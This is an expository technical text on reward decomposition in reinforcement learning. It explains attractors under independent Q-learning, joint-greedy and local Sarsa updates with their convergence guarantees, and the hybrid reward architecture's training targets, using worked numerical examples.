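Fatemi and Tavakoli report that Russell and Zimdars showed with a counterexample that separate Q-learning is suboptimal, and that Laroche and colleagues later analyzed the problem formally. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) cite the illusion of control and the attractor phenomenon together as the reason to train subagents on the arbitrator's policy.

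An *attractor*, in the definition of Laroche and colleagues, is a state where

$$\max_{a} \sum_i Q_i(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i \max_{a} Q_i(s,a)$$

The right side is the summed value of staying put for one step with no reward or penalty. If the agent has an action that does this, the maximum on the left must exclude it, because otherwise the left side could never be smaller than the right. In the waiting example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.62. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor if and only if the arbitrator would choose to stay there, given the option.

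Their second example is a navigation problem. The agent stands against a wall to its south, with one fruit two squares to the north, one two squares to the east and one two squares to the west. Each fruit is worth 1 to its own subagent. Walking straight to a fruit takes two steps, so the reward comes at the second step and is worth $\gamma$. Bumping into the wall costs one step, after which each subagent still expects to walk straight to its fruit, for $\gamma^2$. Moving north brings the agent closer to one fruit but further from the other two, since it can't move diagonally. It then needs three more steps to reach either of those, so each is worth $\gamma^3$. The sums are

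$$\text{wall: } 3\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{north, east or west: } \gamma + 2\gamma^3$$

The agent prefers the wall when $3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Dividing by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives $(2\gamma - 1)(\gamma - 1) < 0$, which is true for every discount between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, the sums are 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for a move, because the northern fruit's subagent gains 0.09 from a step north but the other two lose 0.081 each. These sums are too high, since the best route collects the fruits at steps 2, 6 and 10 and is worth only about 1.88, while the agent at the wall collects nothing.

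With only two of these fruits, the agent would always move, because $\gamma + \gamma^3$ is greater than $2\gamma^2$ for any discount below 1. The subagents that lose by a move can outweigh the one that gains only if there are at least three fruits.

Removing every action that lets the agent stand still doesn't solve the problem, because, as Laroche and colleagues note, an agent can also move around forever within a set of attractors. For instance, if open floor replaces the wall and there is a fourth fruit two squares to the south, then with a discount of 0.9 all four moves from the centre have the same sum, and the agent might go north. Another step north would earn a fruit immediately, and its sum is $1 + 3\gamma^4 = 2.97$. Going back to the centre brings all four fruits within two steps again, and its sum is $4\gamma^2 = 3.24$. So the agent turns back even though a fruit is one step away,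 and it never eats.

### Why randomness does not free the agent

The waiting agent resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss could save the donkey, but Laroche and colleagues argue that randomness won't save the agent. The waiting example has no tie to break, because waiting has the highest sum, 1.62. The agent in the open field does face a tie at the centre, but a random choice there only decides which neighbouring square it visits before turning back.

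Exploration can get an agent some reward by accident. If the waiting agent picks one of its three actions at random on a tenth of its steps, it eventually takes a goal, and its expected return is 0.375 instead of 0. This return is still far below 1, and it falls back to 0 if the designer turns exploration off after training.

Exploration helps the agent at the wall even less. If a random move takes it north, then at a discount of 0.9 the subagents' values add up to 2.31 for going on to the fruit and 2.43 for going back to the wall, so it goes back. To reach a fruit, it must take two random steps in a row towards the same one. If it acts at random on a tenth of its steps, the chance of this on any two steps from the wall is about 0.002.

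### Subagents that can only make progress

Some problems have no attractors. Laroche and colleagues call a subagent *progressive* if no action is worse for it than losing one turn:

$$Q_i(s,a) \ge \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

If every subagent is progressive, there can't be an attractor. Each progressive subagent values every action at least as highly as staying put, so every action's summed value is also at least as high as that of staying put, whereas at an attractor staying put has a higher sum than any action.

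Laroche and colleagues give resource scheduling as an example, where each subagent is responsible for one task. While a machine works on job A, job B loses a turn but keeps the work already done on it. They say the condition is very restrictive. Navigation fails it because a step away from a goal is worse than standing still. The waiting example fails because taking one goal ends the episode and destroys the other, so subagent 1 values "take goal 2" at 0 when a lost turn would leave it with 0.9. In the bunny's world, AvoidWolf isn't progressive, since walking into the wolf is worse than doing nothing. Scheduling can fail it too if jobs have deadlines, because a turn spent on one job may make another impossible to finish in time.

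Freedom from attractors guarantees only that the agent keeps making progress while it can, as Laroche and colleagues stress. It may still do things in the wrong order. Suppose a machine has two jobs and the discount is 0.9. Job A needs one turn and pays 1, and job B needs five turns and pays 2. Both subagents are progressive. Their values for the first turn are:

| First turn | Subagent A | Subagent B | Sum |
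|---|---|---|---|
| Work on A | 1.00 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| Work on B | 0.90 | 1.31 | 2.21 |

The arbitrator starts on job B. Subagent A's value of 0.9 would be right if job A came next, but job B gets more valuable as it nears completion, so the arbitrator stays with it to the end. Job A waits five turns instead of one and is then worth 0.59. The agent earns 1.31 + 0.59 = 1.90, but would have earned 2.18 by doing the short job first. Because both jobs get done, an engineer could easily miss this kind of error, whereas an agent stuck at a wall is hard to overlook.

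### Lowering the discount factor

A designer can also remove attractors by making the subagents care less about the future. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state isn't an attractor if three conditions hold:

- the agent can undo any action with another action, in a world without chance events;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is at most $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

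For an agent that moves in four directions, the limit is 1/3.

To see where the limit comes from, group the subagents by the move each prefers, and add up the value each group expects from its preferred move. Let $G$ be the total for the group with the most at stake and $R$ the total for all the others. If the agent makes the first group's move, that group gets $G$. Every other subagent could undo the move and then do what it wanted, two steps late, so together they get at least $\gamma^2 R$. Staying put would be worth $\gamma(G + R)$. The move is therefore at least as good as staying if

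$$G + \gamma^2 R \;\ge\; \gamma(G + R) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad G \ge \gamma R$$

With four moves there are at most three other groups, none larger than the first, so $R$ is at most $3G$ and a discount of 1/3 is low enough. The open field with four fruits reaches this limit exactly, because its centre is an attractor at any discount above 1/3. At the wall the threshold is 1/2, because only two other groups have a stake. Laroche and colleagues also relax the limit to $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-2)$ for a designer who only needs to keep the agent from getting stuck, since the agent can get stuck only if some action keeps it among the attractors.

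The theorem doesn't cover the bunny example, because FindFood and AvoidWolf both have negative rewards and because the wolf moves on its own, so the bunny can't undo a step. Laroche and colleagues say that a more general result holds for navigation with chance events, but they prove only the version without chance events.

A low discount also doesn't make the agent optimal, even when rewards are measured with that discount. Suppose the discount in the two-job example is 1/3, and job B takes two turns and pays 3.5. The arbitrator again starts with job B and earns a discounted total of 1.28, but it would have earned 1.39 by starting with job A.

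More seriously, a low discount changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose it can have either a reward of 1 at the next step or a reward of 10 at the fifth. With a discount of 0.9, the larger reward is worth 6.56, so the agent goes for it. With a discount of 1/3, it is worth only 0.12, so the agent takes the 1. Each choice is correct for its discount, but the second is not what a designer who wanted the 10 intended. This matters less when the nearest reward is usually the right one, as in the fruit-collecting maze game Pac-Boy, where Laroche and colleagues got near-optimal play with a discount of 0.4.

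Distant rewards also become hard to detect. At a discount of 1/3, a fruit worth 1 that the agent would reach on its tenth step has a value of about 0.00005, compared with 0.39 at a discount of 0.9. A little noise in the rewards is enough to hide a value that small. Laroche and colleagues expect similar trouble when subagents have only approximate information about the state or when actions have uncertain results.

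## Learning rules that restore the global optimum

Independent Q-learning goes wrong because each subagent computes its values as if it will make every future choice itself. Two other learning rules avoid this by having every subagent base its values on the arbitrator's choices. Under local Sarsa, each subagent evaluates the action the agent actually takes next. Under the joint-greedy update, it evaluates the next action with the highest summed value, even if the agent explores by taking a different one. Both rules can lead to an optimal policy for the total reward, but they have different exploration requirements and give the subagents different values during learning.

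### The two rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues write both rules and independent Q-learning as a single algorithm in which only one assignment changes. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```
start with any table Q_i for each subagent i
observe state s and choose action a
repeat:
    take action a; observe the rewards r_i and the next state s'
    g  <- the action with the highest sum of Q_i(s', .) over all i
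    a' <- g, or a random action with probability epsilon
    for each subagent i:
        b <- a'                                   (local Sarsa)
          or g                                    (joint-greedy update)
          or the action with the highest Q_i(s', .)   (independent)
        Q_i(s,a) <- (1 - alpha) Q_i(s,a) + alpha [ r_i + gamma Q_i(s',b) ]
    s <- s';  a <- a'
```

If the episode ends at $s'$, there is no next action and the term in square brackets is just $r_i$.

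The bunny's table from the first section shows how much depends on the choice of $b$. Suppose the bunny has just arrived in that state, where east has the highest sum, and is about to explore by going west. The subagents then use these next values:

| Rule | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.8 (north) | 0.7 (south) | 1.5 |
| Joint-greedy update | 0.6 (east) | 0.5 (east) | 1.1 |
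| Local Sarsa | 0.2 (west) | 0.1 (west) | 0.3 |

Of the three rules, only independent Q-learning has the two subagents evaluate different actions. If the bunny were not exploring, it would go east, and local Sarsa and the joint-greedy update would give identical results.

The program should compute $g$ once per step, before updating any table. When an action leaves the agent where it is, $s'$ is the same state as $s$, so updating FindFood first could change the sums. If the program then recomputed $g$ for AvoidWolf, the subagents might evaluate different actions.

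### Adding the updates

Suppose every subagent uses the joint-greedy update with the same learning rate $\alpha$. Adding their updates for one transition gives

$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\sum_i Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sum_i r_i + \gamma \sum_i Q_i(s',g)\Big]$$

The component rewards add up to the total reward $r$. And since $g$ is the action with the highest sum, the last term is the highest sum available in $s'$. Writing $Q_\Sigma$ for the summed values, the update becomes

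$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_\Sigma(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\Big]$$

which is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore applies to the sum, and the arbitrator ends up choosing optimal actions. Under independent Q-learning, the last term would be a sum of separate maxima, and this step would fail.

Suppose an agent with joint-greedy subagents and a single Q-learner draw the same random numbers, and the subagents' values initially sum to the Q-learner's. The sums will then match the Q-learner's values after every update, and the two agents will always make the same moves. Splitting the reward therefore doesn't make a tabular agent learn faster if every subagent sees the full state. In the bunny's world it also doubles the memory, from 62,500 values to 125,000, but it lets the designer see how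 much each part of the reward contributes to each action's value.

Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, derived the update for teams of agents with separate bodies, such as two predators hunting a prey on a grid. They started with Q-learning for the team's total reward and split that equation into one update per agent, each using the agent's own share of the value of the team's best next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to a single body by treating each type of reward as an agent. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the same update for a robot whose possible actions are the pixels of a camera image, with one map of values for each part of the reward.

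Laroche and colleagues, who call the rule empathic planning, prove its optimality without following the updates. They start from values that have already stopped changing on average:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',g)\,\right]$$

Adding these equations over the subagents gives the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. Its only solution is $Q^*$, so the summed values must equal $Q^*$ if learning converges. This holds for any learning rates, since they don't appear in the equation, but it doesn't prove that learning converges. The step-by-step addition does prove that the sum converges, but only if all the subagents share a learning rate. If FindFood learned at a rate of 0.1 and AvoidWolf at 0.5, the right values would still be a fixed point, but neither argument would prove that the agent reaches it.

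Both proofs also need a discount factor below 1 or some substitute for it. The waiting agent from the previous section can wait and receive nothing, take goal 1 for a reward of 1, or take goal 2 for a reward of 0.8. Without discounting, the Bellman equation for waiting requires only that its value equal the highest action value in the state, and every number from 1 upwards satisfies that. Independent subagents would value waiting at 1.8 in total, and switching them to the joint-greedy update would leave it at 1.8 forever. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies undiscounted problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal, and has to assume that the agent can't circle forever within some set of states. Without that assumption, even an agent that is greedy with respect to the correct optimal values might never reach the goal.

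### The waiting agent under the joint-greedy update

With a discount of 0.9, the joint-greedy update does repair the waiting agent. Suppose it starts from the values that independent Q-learning left behind, 0.90 and 0.72 for waiting, and that the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value completely. The values for taking the goals are already correct. Waiting then changes as follows:

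| Updates | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Sum for waiting | Joint-greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.720 | 1.620 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 1.458 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.583 | 1.312 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.525 | 1.181 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.472 | 1.063 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.425 | 0.957 | Take goal 1 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | Take goal 1 |

As long as waiting has the highest sum, each update multiplies each subagent's value for waiting by 0.9, so the sum also shrinks by a tenth. After five updates the sum drops below 1, the value of taking goal 1, and the agent stops waiting. It will now wait again only by exploration in a later episode. When it does, subagent 1 updates towards 0.9 × 1 and subagent 2 towards 0.9 × 0. These targets add up to 0.9, the true optimal value of waiting one step and then taking goal 1.

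A learning rate of 1 is safe here only because nothing in the example is random. At a rate of 0.1, each wait would lower the sum by 1%, and the agent would wait 49 times before taking goal 1.

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three rules on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. They used linear networks with a separate input for every square, equivalent to a table. Over five runs, the agents that used joint-greedy updates or local Sarsa learned the optimal policy, but the agent with independent subagents did not.

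### Why each subagent's values also converge

An arbitrator needs only correct sums, and many different sets of component values have the same sum. In the waiting example, values of 0.5 and 0.4 for waiting would work as well as 0.9 and 0. But an engineer who wants to know why the agent prefers one action to another needs the individual values to be correct too. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that if a joint-greedy agent learns under the standard conditions for Q-learning, then with probability 1 each subagent's values converge to what the optimal policy earns from that subagent's component of the reward. They describe this as the first such proof for an off-policy method with a split reward.

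The table above shows why it takes some work. Subagent 1 starts with the correct value for waiting, 0.9, but moves away from it for five updates before returning. During those updates, its error grows while the error of the sum shrinks.

Standard convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on the update being a *contraction*. Applying the average update to any two tables of values reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates make all starting tables converge to the same one. The update for summed values is a contraction because the maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any of them.

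A component's value doesn't have it, because a tiny change in the sums can alter which action the subagent evaluates. Here are two tables for the waiting agent that differ by only 0.02, with one update of waiting applied to each at a learning rate of 1:

| | Waiting before (subagents 1, 2) | Sum | Joint-greedy action | Waiting after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.50, 0.51 | 1.01 | Wait | 0.450, 0.459 | 0.909 |
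| Second table | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.99 | Take goal 1 | 0.900, 0 | 0.900 |

The gap between the sums shrinks from 0.02 to 0.009, but the gap between subagent 2's values grows from 0.02 to 0.459.

Juozapaitis and colleagues get round this by showing that the updates become a contraction after a finite number of steps. The reason is easiest to see when every state has one best action. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap between the values of the best and next best actions in a state. In the waiting example the gap is 0.1, between 1.0 for goal 1 and 0.9 for waiting. The summed values converge to $Q^*$, so they eventually all stay within half this gap of their true values. From then on, the joint-greedy action is optimal in every state. Each subagent is then evaluating a fixed policy, which is a contraction, so its earlier errors fade away.

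*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* uses the same kind of gap to show that a learner's greedy choices eventually are all optimal.

The number of updates before this happens is finite but unknown in advance, and it depends on the gap. Suppose goal 2 were worth 0.99 instead of 0.8, making the gap 0.01, and the rewards were noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of $n$ rewards is typically off by $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, so bringing the error down to half the gap takes about 400 tries of each goal, compared with one try when the gap is 0.2. Until then the joint-greedy action can keep changing, and the subagents' values for waiting change with it. During this period the component values may be badly wrong even though the agent already earns nearly as much as it can.

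### Local Sarsa learns the value of an exploring agent

The addition works for local Sarsa as well. Every subagent evaluates the same next action $a'$, so the summed values follow

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_\Sigma(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q_\Sigma(s',a')\right]$$

which is ordinary Sarsa on the total reward. What remains is to ask when ordinary Sarsa finds an optimal policy, and the answer depends on how the agent explores.

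Suppose the waiting agent picks its joint-greedy action with probability 0.7 and otherwise one of its three actions at random. Once goal 1 has the highest sum, the agent takes it with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.1. The value $v$ of waiting must then satisfy

$$v = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.1\,v)$$

so $v = 0.792/0.91$, or about 0.870. That is lower than the 0.9 the joint-greedy update gives, because after waiting the agent sometimes takes the poorer goal or waits again. The number is correct for an agent that explores this much. Of the 0.870, subagent 1 contributes 0.791 and subagent 2 contributes 0.079, the latter entirely from random choices of goal 2. At an exploration rate of 0.1 the total would be 0.891, and at 0.01 it would be 0.899.

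In this example, exploration lowers the value of waiting but doesn't change the agent's preference for goal 1, though in other problems it can change which action is better. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes one with three states and two actions, left and right, where going right leads to a state in which one of the actions carries a penalty. Without exploration, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it often takes the penalized action by accident, and left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. Similarly, a bunny that sometimes moves at random has good reason to keep an extra square between itself and the wolf.

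So for Sarsa to reach an optimal policy, the random moves have to gradually stop, but not too soon. Suppose all the values start at 0 and the waiting agent happens to take goal 2 first. If it never explores, it will take goal 2 in every later episode and never discover that goal 1 gives a larger reward.

Singh and colleagues call the two requirements together GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, and the probability of a non-greedy action must go to zero. They prove that under these conditions the values learned by tabular Sarsa converge to $Q^*$ and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy. In the proof, they write Sarsa's target as the Q-learning target plus a correction, which is $\gamma$ times the difference between the value of the action taken in the new state and the highest action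 value there. The correction is zero on greedy steps, and its average effect disappears because the values stay bounded and exploratory steps become rare.

An exploration rate of $c/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, with $c$ between 0 and 1, qualifies. The rate goes to zero, but the sum $c + c/2 + c/3 + \cdots$ is infinite, which guarantees that no action is abandoned for good. If the rate were $c/n^2$, the sum would be finite. With $c = 0.9$, the agent would then make on average only about 1.5 random choices per state in total, and might well miss an action altogether.

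Even the schedule that qualifies explores very little in practice. With $c = 0.9$, the agent makes about seven random choices in its first thousand visits to a state and about thirteen in its first million. The theorem applies only in the limit and doesn't guarantee how good the policy will be after any finite number of steps.

Many designers keep the exploration rate constant. According to Singh and colleagues, Sarsa then converges to the best policy among those that explore in the prescribed way. They call this somewhat self-contradictory, because the learning rate must still shrink to zero, so the agent keeps exploring but eventually can't learn from what it finds. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for split rewards, in which each subagent's values converge to the correct ones for the exploring policy.

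Local Sarsa is the better choice for an agent that has to explore throughout its working life, because Sarsa's values account for the reward lost to exploring. The joint-greedy update is better for a designer who trains with exploration and then turns it off. With this update, the exploration rate can stay at 0.3 throughout training and the value of waiting will still converge to 0.9.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the joint-greedy update for explanations on the same grounds. A Sarsa agent's component values describe the exploring policy, but an engineer usually wants to explain the greedy policy's behaviour. In the waiting example, the 0.079 would make waiting look useful for goal 2, a goal the greedy agent never takes. They add that reducing exploration isn't a solution, because an explanation compares the chosen action with the alternatives, whose values will be inaccurate without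 a fair amount of exploration.

A variant reduces the part that luck plays in Sarsa. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions. For waiting, subagent $i$ would use

$$0.8\,Q_i(\text{goal 1}) + 0.1\,Q_i(\text{goal 2}) + 0.1\,Q_i(\text{wait})$$

and would settle on the same 0.791 or 0.079 as before, with less random variation on the way. The probabilities have to come from the summed values. If each subagent gave the weight of 0.8 to its own favourite action, it would again be overestimating its influence.

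### When two actions are equally good

Now let both goals be worth 1. Taking either is optimal, and under the joint-greedy update the value of waiting is 0.9 whichever goal the agent would take next. But the split depends on how the arbitrator breaks the tie:

| Tie-breaking rule | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Sum for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goal 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always goal 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
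| Toss a coin each time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The last row is for a learning rate that shrinks, so that the updates average out. At a learning rate of 1, the values for waiting would jump between those in the first two rows with every new toss.

None of this affects how well the agent performs, but it does affect what an engineer can conclude from the component values. Each row correctly describes a different optimal policy, so the claim that the components converge to their values under *the* optimal policy is ambiguous until something determines which policy that is. Suppose the engineer doubles the weight on subagent 2 to see what the current policy would be worth under a different reward. Waiting is then worth 0.9 using the first row and 1.8 using the second.

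A fixed rule such as "take the lower-numbered goal" breaks the tie when the estimates for the two goals are exactly equal, but with noisy rewards they rarely are. The estimates keep overtaking each other, though at longer and longer intervals, and the split for waiting can keep drifting after the sum has settled.

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more damaging form of this in agents that learn a list of values, one for each objective, and rank actions by a utility computed from the list. When the greedy action in a later state changes during learning, the values of an earlier action can mix the results of different policies. Breaking ties by a fixed rule instead of at random reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the greedy action can also change when two utilities are merely close. In one example, the interference grew as the gap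 between them narrowed. Adding the values gives an arbitrator some protection. If two next actions have equal sums, any mixture of their component values has the same sum, so the mixing affects only how the total is split among the subagents. A utility that isn't a simple weighted sum may not have this property, and the agent may then choose the wrong action.

### What the subagents have to be told

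The subagents send the arbitrator their values at every step under any of these rules. The rules differ in what has to come back.

For local Sarsa, the arbitrator only has to tell the subagents which action the agent takes. Simpkins and Isbell attribute the advantage of Sarsa modules to their receiving this global action and using it in their updates. Each subagent also needs its own reward and the new state, but it doesn't need the other subagents' rewards or values.

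The joint-greedy update requires the joint-greedy next action. On most steps the agent also takes this action, so the arbitrator only has to send one action. On exploratory steps it has to send both the action the agent will take and the one the agent would have taken without exploring. If the agent stores transitions and learns from them again later, the arbitrator must also collect fresh values for each stored next state, because the joint-greedy action there may have changed.

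Finding that action means comparing a handful of sums when there is one body, but it can be a hard problem for a team. Kok and Vlassis's two predators have five moves each, and so 25 joint actions, but ten such predators would have nearly ten million. Their method saves computation by specifying in advance which agents need to coordinate in which situations. The agents then work out the best joint action by passing messages to those they depend on.

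### Conditions for the guarantees

Besides the requirements on the split itself, such as a common discount factor, the guarantees for both rules depend on several conditions.

The agent must keep trying every action in every state, so it must be able to keep returning to every state. For local Sarsa to learn a policy that is optimal without exploration, the exploration must also fade over time.

The learning rates for each state and action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update meets both requirements. The infinite sum lets the values move as far as needed from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. All subagents should also use the same rate on each transition.

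The theorems of Singh and colleagues and of Juozapaitis and colleagues both assume that the values are stored in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. Neither covers a neural network, where an update for one state also changes the values of other states.

The component rewards must be on a common scale. Simpkins and Isbell include this condition when they restate Russell and Zimdars's result for Sarsa, although the learning converges without it. If a programmer multiplies AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, the agent will still find an optimal policy for the sum of the rewards it receives. But a capture lowers that sum by ten times as much as FindFood's programmer expected, so the bunny may go hungry to avoid capture.

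Finally, every subagent must observe the full state, because the arbitrator's choices depend on everything that any subagent can see. If FindFood doesn't observe the wolf, it can't tell whether the bunny will walk straight to the food from a given square or have to turn back. Laroche and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that subagents with reduced states will converge, although they never saw the joint-greedy update fail to converge in their experiments.

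## Hybrid reward architecture: trading optimality for easier learning

The joint-greedy update and local Sarsa are both designed to learn the correct joint values. In a small world, an agent can keep those values in a table and learn every one. *Ms. Pac-Man* has far too many states for that, so an agent usually relies on a neural network to generalize from the few situations it has met. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that the correct values may then be a poor learning target, because they depend on every pellet and ghost at once and a network may fit them badly. An agent can play better with a good estimate of simpler, incorrect values than with a bad estimate of the correct ones. Their method, the *hybrid reward architecture*, splits the reward to get simpler values.

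### Choosing what to learn

An arbitrator uses values only to rank actions, so very different values can produce the same behaviour. In the table from the first section, the bunny goes east because the sums are 0.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.3, but it would also go east if they were 0, 1, 0 and 0. Microsoft's blog post on the project, *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*, distinguishes the *performance objective*, which specifies the behaviour the designer wants, from the *training objective*, which supplies the signal the agent learns from. Designers usually use one reward function for both, but they can use separate ones.

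Van Seijen and colleagues call the Q-values that would minimize the learner's error its *training target*. A target is *consistent* if acting greedily on it is optimal for the environment's reward, and *semi-consistent* if doing so gives a good policy that isn't optimal. The correct values $Q^*$ are the default consistent target. The definition of semi-consistent sets no threshold for a good policy, so in practice only an experiment can show whether a target qualifies for a given task.

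An agent can therefore fall short in two ways. Its target may lead to the wrong actions even when learned perfectly, and imperfect learning adds further errors. Van Seijen and colleagues accept some error from the target in the hope of removing more error from learning.

Laroche and colleagues tested this trade without any reinforcement learning. An agent on a 5×5 grid has to collect five randomly placed fruits. The researchers computed exact values for 1,000 random states and trained a network on them directly. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring square had the highest predicted value. Exploration and learning rules played no part, so the result depended only on the choice of values and on how well the network captured them. There were four targets:

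- the fewest steps in which the agent can collect all the remaining fruits, with a minus sign;
- the optimal discounted return;
- the sum of independent subagents' values, $\sum_i \gamma^{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the distance to fruit $i$;
- the same independent values with a separate output for each possible fruit location.

Computing either of the first two requires finding the best of the 120 possible orders for visiting five fruits. Computing the independent values requires only five distances.

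The first two targets gave much better play than the independent ones when values were exact, but the ranking reversed with trained networks. The fewest-steps target was the hardest to learn, followed by the optimal return. The summed independent values were easier, and separate outputs sped up training further. The grid allows more than a million arrangements of an agent and five fruits, so 1,000 samples cover less than a thousandth of them. With far more samples and a large enough network, the correct targets would presumably have caught up. Play with the independent target still got dramatically worse as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors appeared.

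### One network, two possible targets

The architecture is a single network whose lower layers all the subagents can share. Above those layers, the network splits into heads, one for each component reward, and each head outputs a value for every action. A final layer with fixed weights adds up the heads' outputs.

An ordinary deep Q-network, or DQN, can have exactly the same layers. The difference is where the training error enters. A DQN compares the summed output with a target computed from the total reward. The hybrid architecture compares each head's output with a target computed from that head's own reward, and all the heads learn from the same transitions. Van Seijen and colleagues consider two targets for head $i$:

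$$\text{independent maxima:}\quad r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

$$\text{random policy:}\quad r_i + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Using the independent target amounts to independent Q-learning, with its overestimates and attractors. The random-policy target averages the values of the next actions, as if the agent chose its next action uniformly at random. All the heads then evaluate the same policy, so their values add up exactly to the random policy's Q-values for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues point out that this rules out attractors. The random policy is also the same in every state and throughout training, so a subagent can evaluate it without knowing what the other subagents prefer.

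A conference referee for the paper by van Seijen and colleagues suggested the joint-greedy update as a third target. That would restore the correct values but also bring back the difficulty the architecture was meant to avoid.

Later papers often use the architecture's name for only the version with the independent target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) define it this way in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* and compare their own method with that version. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does the same, and objects that the heads then update towards different policies and ignore one another's influence. The objection is right about independent maxima, but van Seijen and colleagues got their best result on the fruit task with the random-policy target, and their *Ms. Pac-Man* agent also used random-policy values. Readers of later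 papers should therefore check which target the name refers to.

### What random-policy values miss

The values of a random policy can guide an agent to good behaviour, as a simple navigation example shows. Suppose a fruit lies at one end of a corridor that is endless in the other direction. With a discount of 0.9, each extra step from the fruit multiplies the random walker's value by about 0.63. Squares nearer the fruit therefore always have higher values, so an agent that acts greedily on these values walks straight to the fruit, even though they were calculated for random movement. However, the values shrink quickly with distance. Ten steps from the fruit, the value is 0.39 for an agent that walks straight to it, but only 0.01 for a random walker.

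Danger causes a more serious problem. Laroche and colleagues remark that an agent with random-policy values would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random sequence of steps on a bridge is likely to end badly. Here is a small version with invented numbers. The agent can take a safe action that pays 1 and ends the episode, or it can step onto a bridge. On the bridge it has three actions, all of which end the episode. One pays 10 and the other two cost 10. With a discount of 0.9, the random-policy value of stepping onto the bridge is

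$$0.9 \times \frac{10 - 10 - 10}{3} = -3$$

and its true optimal value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The agent takes the safe action and earns 1.

Splitting the reward neither causes this mistake nor corrects it. If one subagent receives the gains and another the losses, their values for the bridge are 3 and −6, which add up to the same −3. Independent subagents would get this case right, because both prefer the action that crosses safely. They value the bridge at 9 and 0. The two targets fail in opposite situations, as a comparison with the waiting agent from the section on independent learning shows:

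| Example and action | Independent maxima | Random policy | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting agent: wait | 1.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Waiting agent: take goal 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge agent: safe action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge agent: step onto the bridge | 9.00 | −3.00 | 9.00 |

The independent target makes the first agent wait forever, and the random-policy target keeps the second agent off the bridge.

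An agent that acts greedily on a policy's values does at least as well as that policy. In the bridge example, acting at random from the start is worth −1 on average, acting greedily on the random-policy values earns 1, and the best policy earns a discounted 9. The usual way to close the remaining gap is to evaluate the improved policy, act greedily on its values, and repeat. One more round would be enough here. The agent would already choose the action with reward 10 if placed on the bridge, so evaluating its new policy would raise the bridge's value to 9. But the new policy follows the arbitrator's choices, which may depend on everything that any subagent observes. The random-policy target avoids this complication by stopping after one round.

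Whether one round is enough depends on the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks, drawn from Atari and other common benchmarks and mostly cut to short episodes. Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of them. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 tasks, 80 of them among those 104. The result was a little weaker when *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tested versions of the tasks that randomly repeated the previous action. One round still earned at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of these.

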